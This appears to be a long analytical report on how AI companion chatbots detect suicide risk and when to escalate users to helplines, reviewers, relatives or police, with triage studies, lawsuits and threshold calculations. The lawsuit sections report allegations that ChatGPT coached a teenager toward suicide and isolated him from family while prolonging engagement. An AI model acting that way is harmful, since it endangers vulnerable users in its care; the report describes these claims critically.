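| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 28 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 28 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 28 | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 0 of 28 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 28 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 28 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 28 | 77% |

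Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, but caution doesn't fully explain the differences between them. Qwen missed eight emergencies and still over-triaged more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which missed none. Each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, so missing none is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 12%.

The chatbots did worst on people who needed an appointment within a week, which is probably a common situation among companion users. They got 19.6% of these cases right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, and four chatbots got none right.

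In most of the 23 missed emergencies, the chatbot described how badly the person was coping but did not treat the case as an emergency, often because there was no suicidal intent or violence. In one case, a person with severe panic had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. Seven of the 15 chatbots classified this as something that could wait a day or two, partly because the person had no active suicide plan. A safety system built mainly to detect suicidal intent could easily make the same mistake.

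The chatbots mostly ranked the cases correctly by severity, but over-triaged mainly because they set the cut-offs between categories in different places. The researchers therefore worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as reading its "within 48 hours" as "within a week". Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies. They tested the corrections on new messages about the same 112 cases, so the gain might be smaller with new cases.

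Some of the over-triage may not be a mistake. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases, and two clinicians agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 58% for a clinician and a chatbot. When most clinicians agreed on a level of care that differed from the original label, it was usually more urgent. On the cases with a clear majority, the over-triage rate was 36% against the original labels and 23% against the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, since the study recorded only one as a psychiatrist and had no specialty on record for most of the others.

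The messages were typically 564 words long and included every relevant fact, whereas a real user might write two lines about being tired. The results therefore show how chatbots judge a complete account, but not whether they would ask the questions needed to get one.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 cases, mostly of physical illness (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

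ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, the result that drew the most attention. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that needed only care at home. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when the case included remarks from friends or family, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. The influence of such remarks could matter for mental health too, because people with depression often hear that they are just stressed.

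The 51.6% is a weak estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in emergencies. It comes from four cases about two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke.

The answer format also matters. The original test required an answer of one of four letters and did not allow clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models, without the 16 variations. On the four emergency cases, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original instructions. It rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages in everyday language and let the models answer freely, then fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages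 with a single letter.

Every free-text "miss" was advice to see someone the same day, which the scoring counted as 24 to 48 hours. Many of the answers were conditional, for example telling the patient to go to hospital if a home test gave a high reading. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't show that its errors were harmless, but they show that the scoring could count reasonable advice as a failure.

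More recent models seem to make fewer triage errors, and to split them more evenly between under-triage and over-triage, at least on physical illness. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of respiratory cases and over-triaged 5.3%. It still under-triaged four of the 50 high-risk cases.

The service's inconsistent crisis alerts are more relevant to companions, and this finding doesn't depend on how anyone scored the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without normal medical results, and recorded whether a banner with a crisis line appeared. They tested 16 versions of each of the 14 cases. The banner appeared in only four cases and was absent from every version of the other ten.

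One scenario described a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with normal blood tests, although normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person any safer. ChatGPT Health still advised the patient to see someone within 24 to 48 hours in every version, which the study's doctors considered acceptable. The banner evidently worked separately from the written advice, so a user could get sensible advice but no crisis line.

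Ramaswamy and colleagues also call the alerts inverted, because they were less reliable for people who had a method in mind. The banner appeared in one of six such cases and three of the other eight. These are too few cases to establish that pattern. The finding that the banner appeared inconsistently is well supported, though OpenAI may have changed the banner since January.

### AI intake tools

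Some Talking Therapies services already use AI at referral, but a clinician still makes the decision. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allows services to use two chatbots, Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, while the companies collect more evidence. Both ask people about their problems before the first assessment. Limbic Access gives the clinician a summary that includes questionnaire results and a level of risk. According to NICE's *Information about the technologies*, about 40% of services use Limbic Access, which costs roughly £4 to £7 per referral.

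The best evidence for Limbic is that it helps people reach services. A summary published by INAHTA, an international network of health technology agencies, cites a study in which referrals rose by 15% at services that used Limbic and by 6% with other methods of self-referral. Limbic employees led that study. The independent assessors found no reports of harm. But more referrals don't mean that more people get the right level of treatment, and they could lengthen the queue for the higher step.

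These tools offer little reassurance about companions, because a clinician speaks to the person soon after Limbic assesses them and may notice if it underestimated their risk. A companion's mistake may go unnoticed unless the user tells someone else.

### A step-up rule for a companion

Some users talk to an AI companion every day, which gives it one advantage over a therapist, but it lacks almost everything else that stepped care relies on.

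| Part of the rule | Talking Therapies | What a companion would need |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | A questionnaire at assessment | A good moment to ask, and the user's consent |
| Repeat scores | A questionnaire at every session | Fixed dates, however the conversation is going |
| History | A clinical record | Stored scores that the user can see and correct |
| Decision | A therapist, with a supervisor to consult | A written rule that the model can't talk itself out of |
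| Higher step | Longer therapy in the same service | An outside service with room for the user |

The companion could offer the student the PHQ-9 once low mood had come up in several conversations. It would repeat the questionnaire every two weeks, the period its questions cover. If the score was still 10 or more after eight weeks and had not fallen by at least six points, the companion would recommend a human service. The eight-week wait comes from the Dutch trial and may be too long, since a companion is not a proven treatment and the student might do better to seek therapy straight away. A falling score wouldn't prove that the companion had helped, because many people improve anyway, but the rule depends only on whether the student is still unwell.

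Some signs should override the schedule. A positive answer to the ninth question calls for a direct conversation about suicide that day. A six-point rise is a reason to step up care immediately. So is not eating or being unable to look after one's children, even if the user denies any thought of suicide. Signs of psychosis, mania or trauma should lead to a referral without a trial period, since guided self-help is not the usual starting point for these conditions. A person in a manic episode might also score very low on a depression questionnaire.

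The next step can be less intensive than seeing a therapist. *Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* describes a small Canadian trial in which patients could move from written messages to phone calls, video calls and finally a psychiatrist. Of the 28 people who started treatment in the stepped group, 20 received some extra support, which for 15 of them was a phone call. Fifteen of the 28 finished the programme, compared with nine of 28 in the control group. The trial is too small to show that the calls made the difference, but it suggests that a company could provide a useful middle step with a modest number of staff.

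A companion without staff of its own can only make a referral. If the local service has a six-month queue, the companion should tell the student, suggest other options such as a family doctor, and keep repeating the questionnaire while the student waits. If the student stops answering it, the companion should ask how they are, because people may drop out when they get better or when they get worse.

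## What missed cases and false alarms cost

A missed case can end in a death, while most false alarms cause little more than annoyance. But false alarms do more damage at higher levels of handover, and some lead to missed cases later. These harms count against handing over everyone who might conceivably be at risk.

Most missed cases don't end in death either. The 92%-sensitive detector from the earlier example would miss 120 people with signs of suicidal planning in every million users. If Litman's estimate for high-risk people applied to them, about four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some of the others would injure themselves, and many would spend longer in distress than they had to.

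### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in spring 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide and isolated him from the people close to him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the case the first of its kind against the company.

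The parents also say that OpenAI's systems detected the danger but that the company alerted nobody. In the part of their complaint quoted by Tech Policy Press, they say the systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that the system let the conversations continue because OpenAI valued engagement over their son's safety.

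OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

Both sets of numbers could be correct, because a system can flag 377 messages and make 100 referrals that each leave it to a 16-year-old to seek help. If the parents' figures are right, a more sensitive detector would have made little difference, because the existing one had already found the risk many times, and a rule to notify someone at 90% confidence would have been triggered 23 times. But the complaint covers only one user, who died. It doesn't establish how many novelists and other users who were not at risk also wrote messages that scored above 90%, or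 whether such a rule would have been workable.

No court had ruled on these claims by early December 2026. In February of that year, a judge joined the Raine case with 11 others in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company in October.

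### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had hidden the depth of her distress from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. She had written about it in nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her parents chose not to sue.

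Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, said in an interview with Hepburn, *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, that her daughter had told the chatbot she would kill herself after Thanksgiving. Reiley says a human therapist who heard such a plan would have had an ethical duty to act, and in many cases a legal one.

Rottenberg's family did learn of a crisis before her death, which makes this a less clear missed case than it first appears. In mid-December she phoned her parents and said she had considered taking her own life. They drove to her at once, but she persuaded them that it had been a passing thought. She died about seven weeks later.

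Those seven weeks don't prove that an earlier notification would have failed. It could have reached her parents in November and led them to contact her therapist, or it might have led to the same reassurances from their daughter. How much the message disclosed would also have mattered. OpenAI's current Trusted Contact alert, which contains no transcript, would not have told them that she had a plan.

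ChatGPT also has so many users that some will die by suicide after talking to it even if it has no effect on anyone. NPR cites a figure of 900 million weekly users. If they die by suicide at the general population's rate of about 100 per million a year, about 90,000 will die this way each year, and some of them will have told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts. To find out whether handovers prevent deaths, researchers would have to compare similar users who were and weren't handed over. Individual cases are better evidence of how a system can fail than of what would have saved the person.

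### Unneeded cards and messages to relatives

An unneeded helpline card only briefly irritates a novelist. Someone who is lonely but not suicidal may take the card as a sign that the chatbot wants to be rid of them, and stop talking. Ending the conversation is worse. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may itself harm them, because it abandons them.

A badly worded card may do the most harm to people who really are in danger. With 900 million users, the detector with 92% sensitivity and 99% specificity would show about nine million unneeded cards a week and 1.2 million to people with signs of suicidal planning. If one in 100 people in each group closed the app in annoyance, about 90,000 people who were not suicidal would lose a conversation, as would 12,000 people with signs of suicidal planning who may have told nobody else. Better wording would help both groups,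 whereas a higher threshold would withhold the card from some of the people who need it.

A mistaken message to a relative is harder to undo. The relative learns something private and may be frightened, and the user may have to explain that the companion misread a short story or a bad joke. Depending on the family, this would start a useful conversation or a long argument. These harms are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal.

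### Police visits

A relative who can't reach the user may call the police. For someone who is not in danger, that can mean officers at the door, questions in front of the neighbours and perhaps a trip to hospital.

Crisis lines have faced this problem for decades. A 2016 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues covered 491 callers whom counsellors at eight American centres had judged to be at imminent risk. The counsellors got the caller to take part in a plan to stay safe in about three quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. Many people at the highest level of risk can therefore accept help if a trained person has time to talk to them. The study records only what the counsellors did, so it can't show whether an unwanted visit left callers better off.

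Police visits occasionally end in a death. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States recorded signs of mental illness in roughly one in five of the people killed. Most such shootings begin in other ways than a welfare check, and most checks end peacefully, so this figure doesn't measure the risk of a check. But it shows why "send someone to be safe" is poor advice for people who have reason to fear the police.

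### Involuntary admission

The best evidence on the harm of an unneeded handover comes from *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of involuntary hospital admission in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Welle works for the county's human services department.

The process often starts when a worried relative calls a county hotline. An official decides whether the account is serious enough and approves 84% of calls. Police then take the person to an emergency department, where a physician can order a hold of up to five days. Physicians did so in 78% of the evaluations in the study.

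Physicians tend to admit the patients who seem most unwell, so simply comparing people who were and weren't admitted would be misleading. Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by using the way hospitals assign cases. A physician who becomes free takes the next patient on the list, so chance largely determines whether a patient sees a physician who admits few patients or one who admits many. One physician admitted only 11% of patients, while 46 admitted everyone they evaluated.

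The researchers analysed 16,630 first evaluations of adults between 2014 and 2023 and compared patients who could have seen the same set of physicians. The comparison gives an estimate for "judgment call" patients, whom some physicians would admit and others would release with a referral to voluntary care.

| Outcome within three months | Base rate | Estimated effect of admission |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage point higher |
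| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 percentage points higher |

Among 1,000 such patients, admission would lead to about ten extra deaths. Emanuel and colleagues suspect that hospital stays disrupt people's lives, because they also found lower employment and earnings afterwards, and more use of homeless shelters among people who had not recently stayed in one. More than half the patients had been employed in the year before, so they had jobs to lose. Admission made little difference to whether people later received outpatient care or took their medication.

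This is a preliminary paper about one county, where physicians admit an unusually high share of patients. Its estimate for deaths combines suicides with drug overdoses, and is imprecise because such deaths are rare. The estimate also doesn't apply to patients whom every physician would admit, who may benefit from admission. But other evidence gives little reason to assume that admission protects people in borderline cases. Emanuel and colleagues cite a California study of people treated in emergency departments for self-harm, which found no clear evidence that admission reduced their risk of suicide.

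Few false alarms from a chatbot would lead to a hospital admission. In Allegheny County, the official can turn down callers who did not see or hear the worrying behaviour themselves, and a relative who knows only that self-harm "came up" in a chat might not qualify. A physician would probably also send home a novelist who was healthy. The study is more relevant to users in real distress but not clearly in immediate danger. Chatbots have the most trouble with these cases, and physicians disagree about them too.

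### People who stop disclosing

Reiley thinks many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot lacks "the power to rat them out". If she is right, once a company starts notifying relatives or the police, the people it most wants to find will tell its chatbot less. If OpenAI had done this, Reiley's daughter might have told ChatGPT as little as she told her therapist.

Some evidence of this fear comes from therapy. In a 2020 study, Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary admission. The sample was small and included only people who had concealed such thoughts, so it doesn't show how many others a reporting rule would deter. People may also behave differently with software than with a therapist.

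Deterring even a modest share of users from disclosing could outweigh the benefit of a good detector. Among 1,000 users who would disclose a suicide plan if they thought the conversation was confidential, a detector with 92% sensitivity would catch 920 and miss 80. If a notification policy led one in five to keep quiet, the detector would catch 736 of the 800 who still disclosed. Missed cases, including the 200 users who kept quiet, would rise from 80 to 264.

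The company might not notice, because its tests would still show 92% sensitivity. A test based on conversations can't include a disclosure that nobody made. The 200 silent users would also lose any gentler help the chatbot could have offered, such as a safety plan or encouragement to tell a friend.

How much people hold back probably depends on what they expect to happen. A user who knows that the chatbot will ask first, and that only a specific kind of danger leads to a notification, has less to fear than one who thinks any dark remark could bring the police. A vague warning that the company "may take action" could make many people hold back who would never have triggered an alert.

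### Asking about suicide is not the same as acting

People who think false alarms are harmless can cite good evidence that asking about suicide doesn't cause it. In the best-known trial, published in 2005, Gould and colleagues randomly assigned classes at six New York State high schools, with 2,342 students in total, to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who were asked about suicide reported having suicidal thoughts since the survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among students who were depressed or had previously attempted suicide, those who were asked seemed, if anything, less distressed.

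A chatbot shouldn't avoid a direct question for fear of planting the idea. Asking may even prevent a false alarm further up the ladder.

The trial's results support asking freely, but they don't support treating every later step as equally safe. The trial compared being asked with not being asked, and didn't test what happens when someone gets an unexpected visit from the police. It also involved a school survey, so it can't rule out that a companion that asks the same question every night would become tiresome or teach its users to say no.

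### Reviewers, alarm fatigue and crisis lines

False alarms also take time from people who could be helping someone else. The table shows the weekly workload if OpenAI had staff review every user the detector flagged, assuming 900 million users, 92% sensitivity, five minutes per case and 30 hours of reviewing per person per week.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 10.2 million | 2.1 million |
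| Share flagged by mistake | 88% | 42% |
| Hours of review | 852,000 | 178,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 28,000 | 5,900 |

Five minutes per review is a guess, and a long conversation could take much longer. An opt-in scheme would need far fewer reviewers. If 1% of users took part and were no more likely than others to be at risk, about 280 could handle the first scenario. If a company employs too few reviewers, cases wait in a queue. Someone planning suicide that night may wait behind seven people who are in no danger and become a missed case even though the detector worked.

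Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned that an estimated 85% to 99% of bedside monitor alarms needed no response, and that staff coped by turning the volume down or switching alarms off. Hospitals had reported 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents over three and a half years. Text reviewers work under different conditions, but a detector with a PPV of 12% would give them a similar proportion of false alarms.

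The same thing can happen to everyone else who receives alerts. A user who has seen the same banner during every sad conversation may not read it in a crisis. A sister who has rushed over for two false alarms may wait until morning when a third alert comes.

Crisis lines would also be busier, though less so than the number of unneeded cards suggests. If one in 100 of the 10.2 million flagged users contacted a helpline, crisis lines worldwide would receive about 100,000 extra contacts a week. Someone who was only writing a novel is unlikely to call, so many of the extra callers would be people who wanted help. That would be a success for the chatbot, but without more counsellors, everyone would wait longer.

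### Who bears the costs

Teenagers may benefit most from a notification, because the adults around them can act but often do not know that anything is wrong. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family allege in a lawsuit, reported by The San Francisco Focal, that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts weeks earlier, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father says the family had thought he was completely safe. If the allegations are true, a message to his parents would have given them information they did not have.

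For another teenager, a parent may be the cause of the distress. A message home could expose a child to more abuse, or reveal that they are gay to a family that will throw them out. An adult with a violent partner faces a similar danger if the partner is the contact or reads the alert first. Adults can at least choose a different contact, but a child usually can't choose which parent a company treats as responsible for them. A system that can notify only parents will protect some children and endanger others, and the chatbot may have too little information about the home to tell which children are at risk from an alert.

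Police visits are riskier for people from heavily policed groups, and the harm an admission does also depends on a person's circumstances. The patients in Allegheny County who had jobs earned an average of about $23,000 in the year before their evaluation, and people on such wages may not be able to miss a week of work. People who have already had a forced admission have the most reason to stay silent next time, and some of them are at high risk.

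For the company, a missed case can bring a lawsuit and national news coverage, whereas a person who feels brushed off by a helpline card usually just closes the app. Emanuel and colleagues describe a similar pressure on physicians, who may admit borderline patients partly to protect themselves from blame. A chatbot company can protect itself most cheaply by showing more helpline cards. Human review and follow-up cost far more, and Reiley doubts that companies will voluntarily add safeguards that discourage use. These incentives could easily lead a company to show too many cards without employing enough people to respond when a card isn't enough.

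## How to set an escalation threshold

An escalation threshold is the level of estimated risk at which a system takes a given handover step. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but causes more false alarms, so whoever sets it must decide how many unneeded handovers to accept for each needed one. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, and they have had a simple rule for it since the 1970s.

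### Deriving the rule

Suppose a handover does an amount of good B for a person who needs it and an amount of harm C to a person who doesn't. If p is the probability that a user needs it, the expected good is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. The handover is worth making when

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + B).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits this result to Pauker and Kassirer and gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/C), where B is the good a needed notification does and C is the harm an unneeded one does. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so nobody has to measure either in money or years of life. If B is five times C, the threshold is one in six, or about 17%.

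The rule also works backwards, from a threshold to how bad someone considers each error. A man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A company that notified relatives only when it was at least 50% sure of a crisis would be treating an unneeded message as just as bad as a missed crisis, even if nobody there had compared the two.

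B is the average good that the step does for someone who needs it, which may be quite small for a helpline card. Setting B at the value of a life would overstate it, because most people with signs of suicidal planning will not die by suicide, and a handover won't save all of those who would. It would also justify sending the police to almost anyone.

### Net benefit and decision curves

To judge a detector, a company has to add up the good and harm across everyone it checks. Net benefit is one way to do this:

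net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of people checked and p the threshold. The fraction p/(1 − p) equals C/B, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as correct flags. At a threshold of 20%, the fraction is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one correct flag.

Vickers and Elkin built a method around this formula in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). An analyst picks a threshold, flags everyone whose estimated risk reaches it, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this for other thresholds to draw a curve. A second curve shows the net benefit of acting on everyone. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The best policy at any threshold is the one with the highest net benefit.

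Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, applied this to 740 men with a suspicious blood test, 192 of whom turned out to have prostate cancer. A statistical model did better than giving every man a biopsy at thresholds from about 10%, and better than giving no biopsies at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers guessed that most men would choose a threshold between 10% and 40%, so the model would help at any threshold in that range. People can therefore agree that a tool is worth using even if they disagree about the weights.

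The detector in the million-user example, with 92% sensitivity and 99% specificity, made 1,380 correct flags and 9,985 false alarms. It does better than never acting at any threshold below 12.1%, the share of its flags that were correct (its PPV), and better than acting on everyone at any threshold above about 0.01%. So it is useful for any step where one needed handover justifies between about 7 and 8,200 unneeded ones.

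### A threshold for each step

That range is wide, but it doesn't cover every level of handover. The weights in this table are only illustrative, because nobody has good measurements of how much harm an unneeded card or notification does.

| Step | One needed handover is worth | Threshold | Net benefit of acting on every flag, per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline card | 1,000 unneeded cards | 0.1% | 1,370 |
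| Human review | 50 unneeded reviews | 2% | 1,180 |
| Notification | 5 unneeded notifications | 17% | −617 |

The detector's PPV of 12% is easily high enough to justify a card or a review, but too low to justify a notification. Messaging someone about every flagged user would cause a net harm equal in size to the benefit of 617 needed notifications. The unit differs between rows, so the figures don't show that cards do more good than reviews. A single threshold for the whole ladder would either withhold cards from people who need them or send thousands of mistaken messages to relatives.

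With these weights, even showing the card to all million users would be better than showing it to nobody, because the base rate of 0.15% is above the 0.1% threshold. In practice, users would soon develop alarm fatigue, which would reduce B.

Developers of other health tools reason similarly. *Preparing for the bedside* describes a model that predicts postpartum depression. The researchers chose a low threshold because they assumed that follow-up would do minimal harm.

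Tests of chatbots also weight missed risks and false alarms differently. The VERA-MH rubric by Belli and colleagues rates ignoring a sign of risk as having high potential for harm, and flagging a clearly harmless remark as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. That is sensible for testing a chatbot's replies, where a false alarm means the user is asked an unnecessary question. A company that used the same weights to decide when to send notifications would send too many.

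### The marginal case

A PPV of 12% is an average over everyone the detector flags, and users near the cut-off are less likely than that to need help. If the detector gives a score, the company can split the flagged users into bands by score. This split is invented, but it adds up to the same 1,380 correct flags and 9,985 false alarms.

| Score band | Flagged users | Users who need a handover | PPV | Steps justified |
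|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | Card, review, notification |
| Middle | 4,000 | 600 | 15% | Card, review |
| Low | 6,365 | 80 | 1.3% | Card |

Leaving the low band out of review raises the net benefit from 1,180 to 1,226. Across all flagged users, 12% needed help, well above the 2% required to justify review. In the low band, however, reviewers would read about 80 private conversations for each person who needed help, which is more than the weights allow. The change is much larger for notifications, where acting only on the high band raises the net benefit from −617 to 640.

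A company can test a proposed cut-off by checking the cases just below it. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues ran their LLM judge four times on each conversation. In September, a flag in any one run was enough to escalate a conversation, but by December it took three. The researchers could therefore use the September conversations to check what the stricter rule would miss. They found three cases of self-injury in which the user had not received the full safety protocol. The judge had flagged all three in at least three runs, so the stricter rule would have escalated them too. This supports the higher cut-off, but three failures are too few to rule out occasional misses below it.

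### Adding a human reviewer

Reviewers can make notifications worthwhile even for the lower bands. Suppose they read all 11,365 flagged conversations and recognise 90% of the people who need a notification, as in the earlier example, but clear 95% of the others instead of 90%.

| Per million users | Detector alone | Detector and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notifications | 1,380 | 1,242 |
| Unneeded notifications | 9,985 | 499 |
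| Missed cases | 120 | 258 |
| PPV | 12% | 71% |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 83% |
| Net benefit at the 17% threshold | −617 | 1,142 |

The number of missed cases more than doubles, but the fall in false alarms easily makes up for it on these weights.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, but they may not be, because both judge the same text. A first-person short story that fools the classifier may also fool the reviewer. If reviewers cleared only half the false alarms, about 5,000 would get through and PPV would be 20%, barely above the threshold. Correlated errors could also mean that the reviewer catches more than 90% of the real cases they see, because the detector has already missed many of the users who hint or write in code, and those who reach the reviewer may be easier than average to recognise.

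In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this kind of two-stage decision, using the case of a doctor who can order a further test. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat straight away above the upper one. Human review and a clarifying question from the chatbot are both tests in this sense.

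If having a stranger read the conversation does a twentieth of the harm of an unneeded notification, the lower threshold in this example is about 2% and the upper one about 62%. Above 62%, a reviewer would do more harm by mistakenly clearing people who need help than they would prevent by stopping false alarms. On these numbers, a company should notify someone about users in the high band without waiting for a review.

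OpenAI instead has a person review every Trusted Contact notification before it goes out. That may still be the right policy, since a score of 70% might not mean a 70% probability, and a few badly mistaken notifications could discourage people from using the feature. But reviews have to be quick, because a delay of several hours could do more harm to someone in immediate danger than a mistaken notification would.

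### The threshold set by staffing

A company can choose a sensible threshold but employ too few people to apply it. Suppose the company in the example wants to review everyone the detector flags, but its staff can read only 1,000 of the 11,365 conversations in time. If they start with the highest scores, they will see 700 of the 1,380 people whom the detector correctly flagged. If they read the conversations in order of arrival, they will see about 120. The detector still has 92% sensitivity, but the service as a whole finds 47% of the people who need help in the first case and 8% in the second.

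The true threshold is then the score of the last conversation anyone reads. It changes with holidays, staff turnover and the number of users, and the company may not notice. On a busy Sunday, reviewers may never read a message they would have read promptly on a quiet Tuesday.

Limited staffing is sometimes a good reason to raise the threshold. When the queue is full, each unneeded review delays another person's, so C is larger than usual. But the company can also hire more reviewers, and it should compare the cost of hiring them with the harm to people whose conversations would otherwise go unread.

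Clinical algorithms often use a cut-off based on rank instead of harm. Spittal and colleagues found that the 95th percentile, which flags the top 5% of scores, is a common choice. This makes the workload predictable, but it flags 50,000 people in every million whether 1,500 or 15,000 of them need help, and whether the next step is a leaflet or a hospital admission.

### Turning scores into probabilities

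The threshold formula needs well-calibrated risk estimates, and a classifier's raw scores are often far too confident. The Raine family's complaint mentions messages that OpenAI's systems flagged with more than 90% confidence, but without calibration data nobody can tell what share of such messages come from someone in danger.

To calibrate a detector, a company has clinicians label a sample of conversations that the model was not trained on. It then fits a curve that converts each score into the share of conversations with that score that were labeled positive. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used an S-shaped curve for this before calculating net benefit. The Ash judge's four runs could also serve as a crude score if clinicians worked out what share of the conversations flagged one, two, three or four times contained a real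 risk.

Setting a threshold requires labelling many users because few of them need a handover. At a base rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 who do. The company would have to label extra cases that its detector scores highly, then correct its estimates for the oversampling. It would also have to label some low-scoring cases to learn about the people the detector misses.

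Calibration can also fail when a company moves its detector to a new product. Suppose a detector is well calibrated among users with a base rate of 1%, and the company then uses it in a general assistant where the base rate is 0.15%. A score of 20% now corresponds to a true risk of about 3.6%. A notification rule that was reasonable in the first product would mostly send false alarms in the second.

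If only the base rate has changed, the company can correct for it by multiplying the odds for each score by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which here is about 0.15. This assumes that people in danger write the same way in both products, and that everyone else does too. If the new users are younger, speak another language or mostly write fiction, the company needs new labels. A single product's users can also change over time, so somebody has to keep checking for drift.

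Skipping this step wastes much of a good detector's value. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of heart surgery risk models, makes the general point that poor calibration lowers net benefit even when a model ranks patients by risk well.

### How accurate a suicide forecast must be

The weights so far have been invented. Researchers have estimated some real ones for forecasts of suicide, but these need a slightly different rule. In these forecasts, "needing help" means that a person will attempt suicide, and help prevents only some attempts. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that when help is meant to prevent the event being forecast, the threshold is the harm of the help divided by the share of events it prevents. Suppose a programme of phone calls prevents 17% of attempts and is as unwelcome to the average patient as a 0.1-percentage-point rise in the risk of an attempt.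 The programme would be worth offering to anyone whose risk is above about 0.6%.

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) used published data to estimate how accurate a prediction would have to be to justify its cost. It simulated American adults who have a primary care doctor. Of every 100,000 such adults, about 15 die by suicide each year and 175 attempt it. Patients the model flagged had a short appointment and were then offered either follow-up calls or a course of CBT.

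| | Safety plan and follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amount | About four calls | About 12 sessions |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed, for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed, for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

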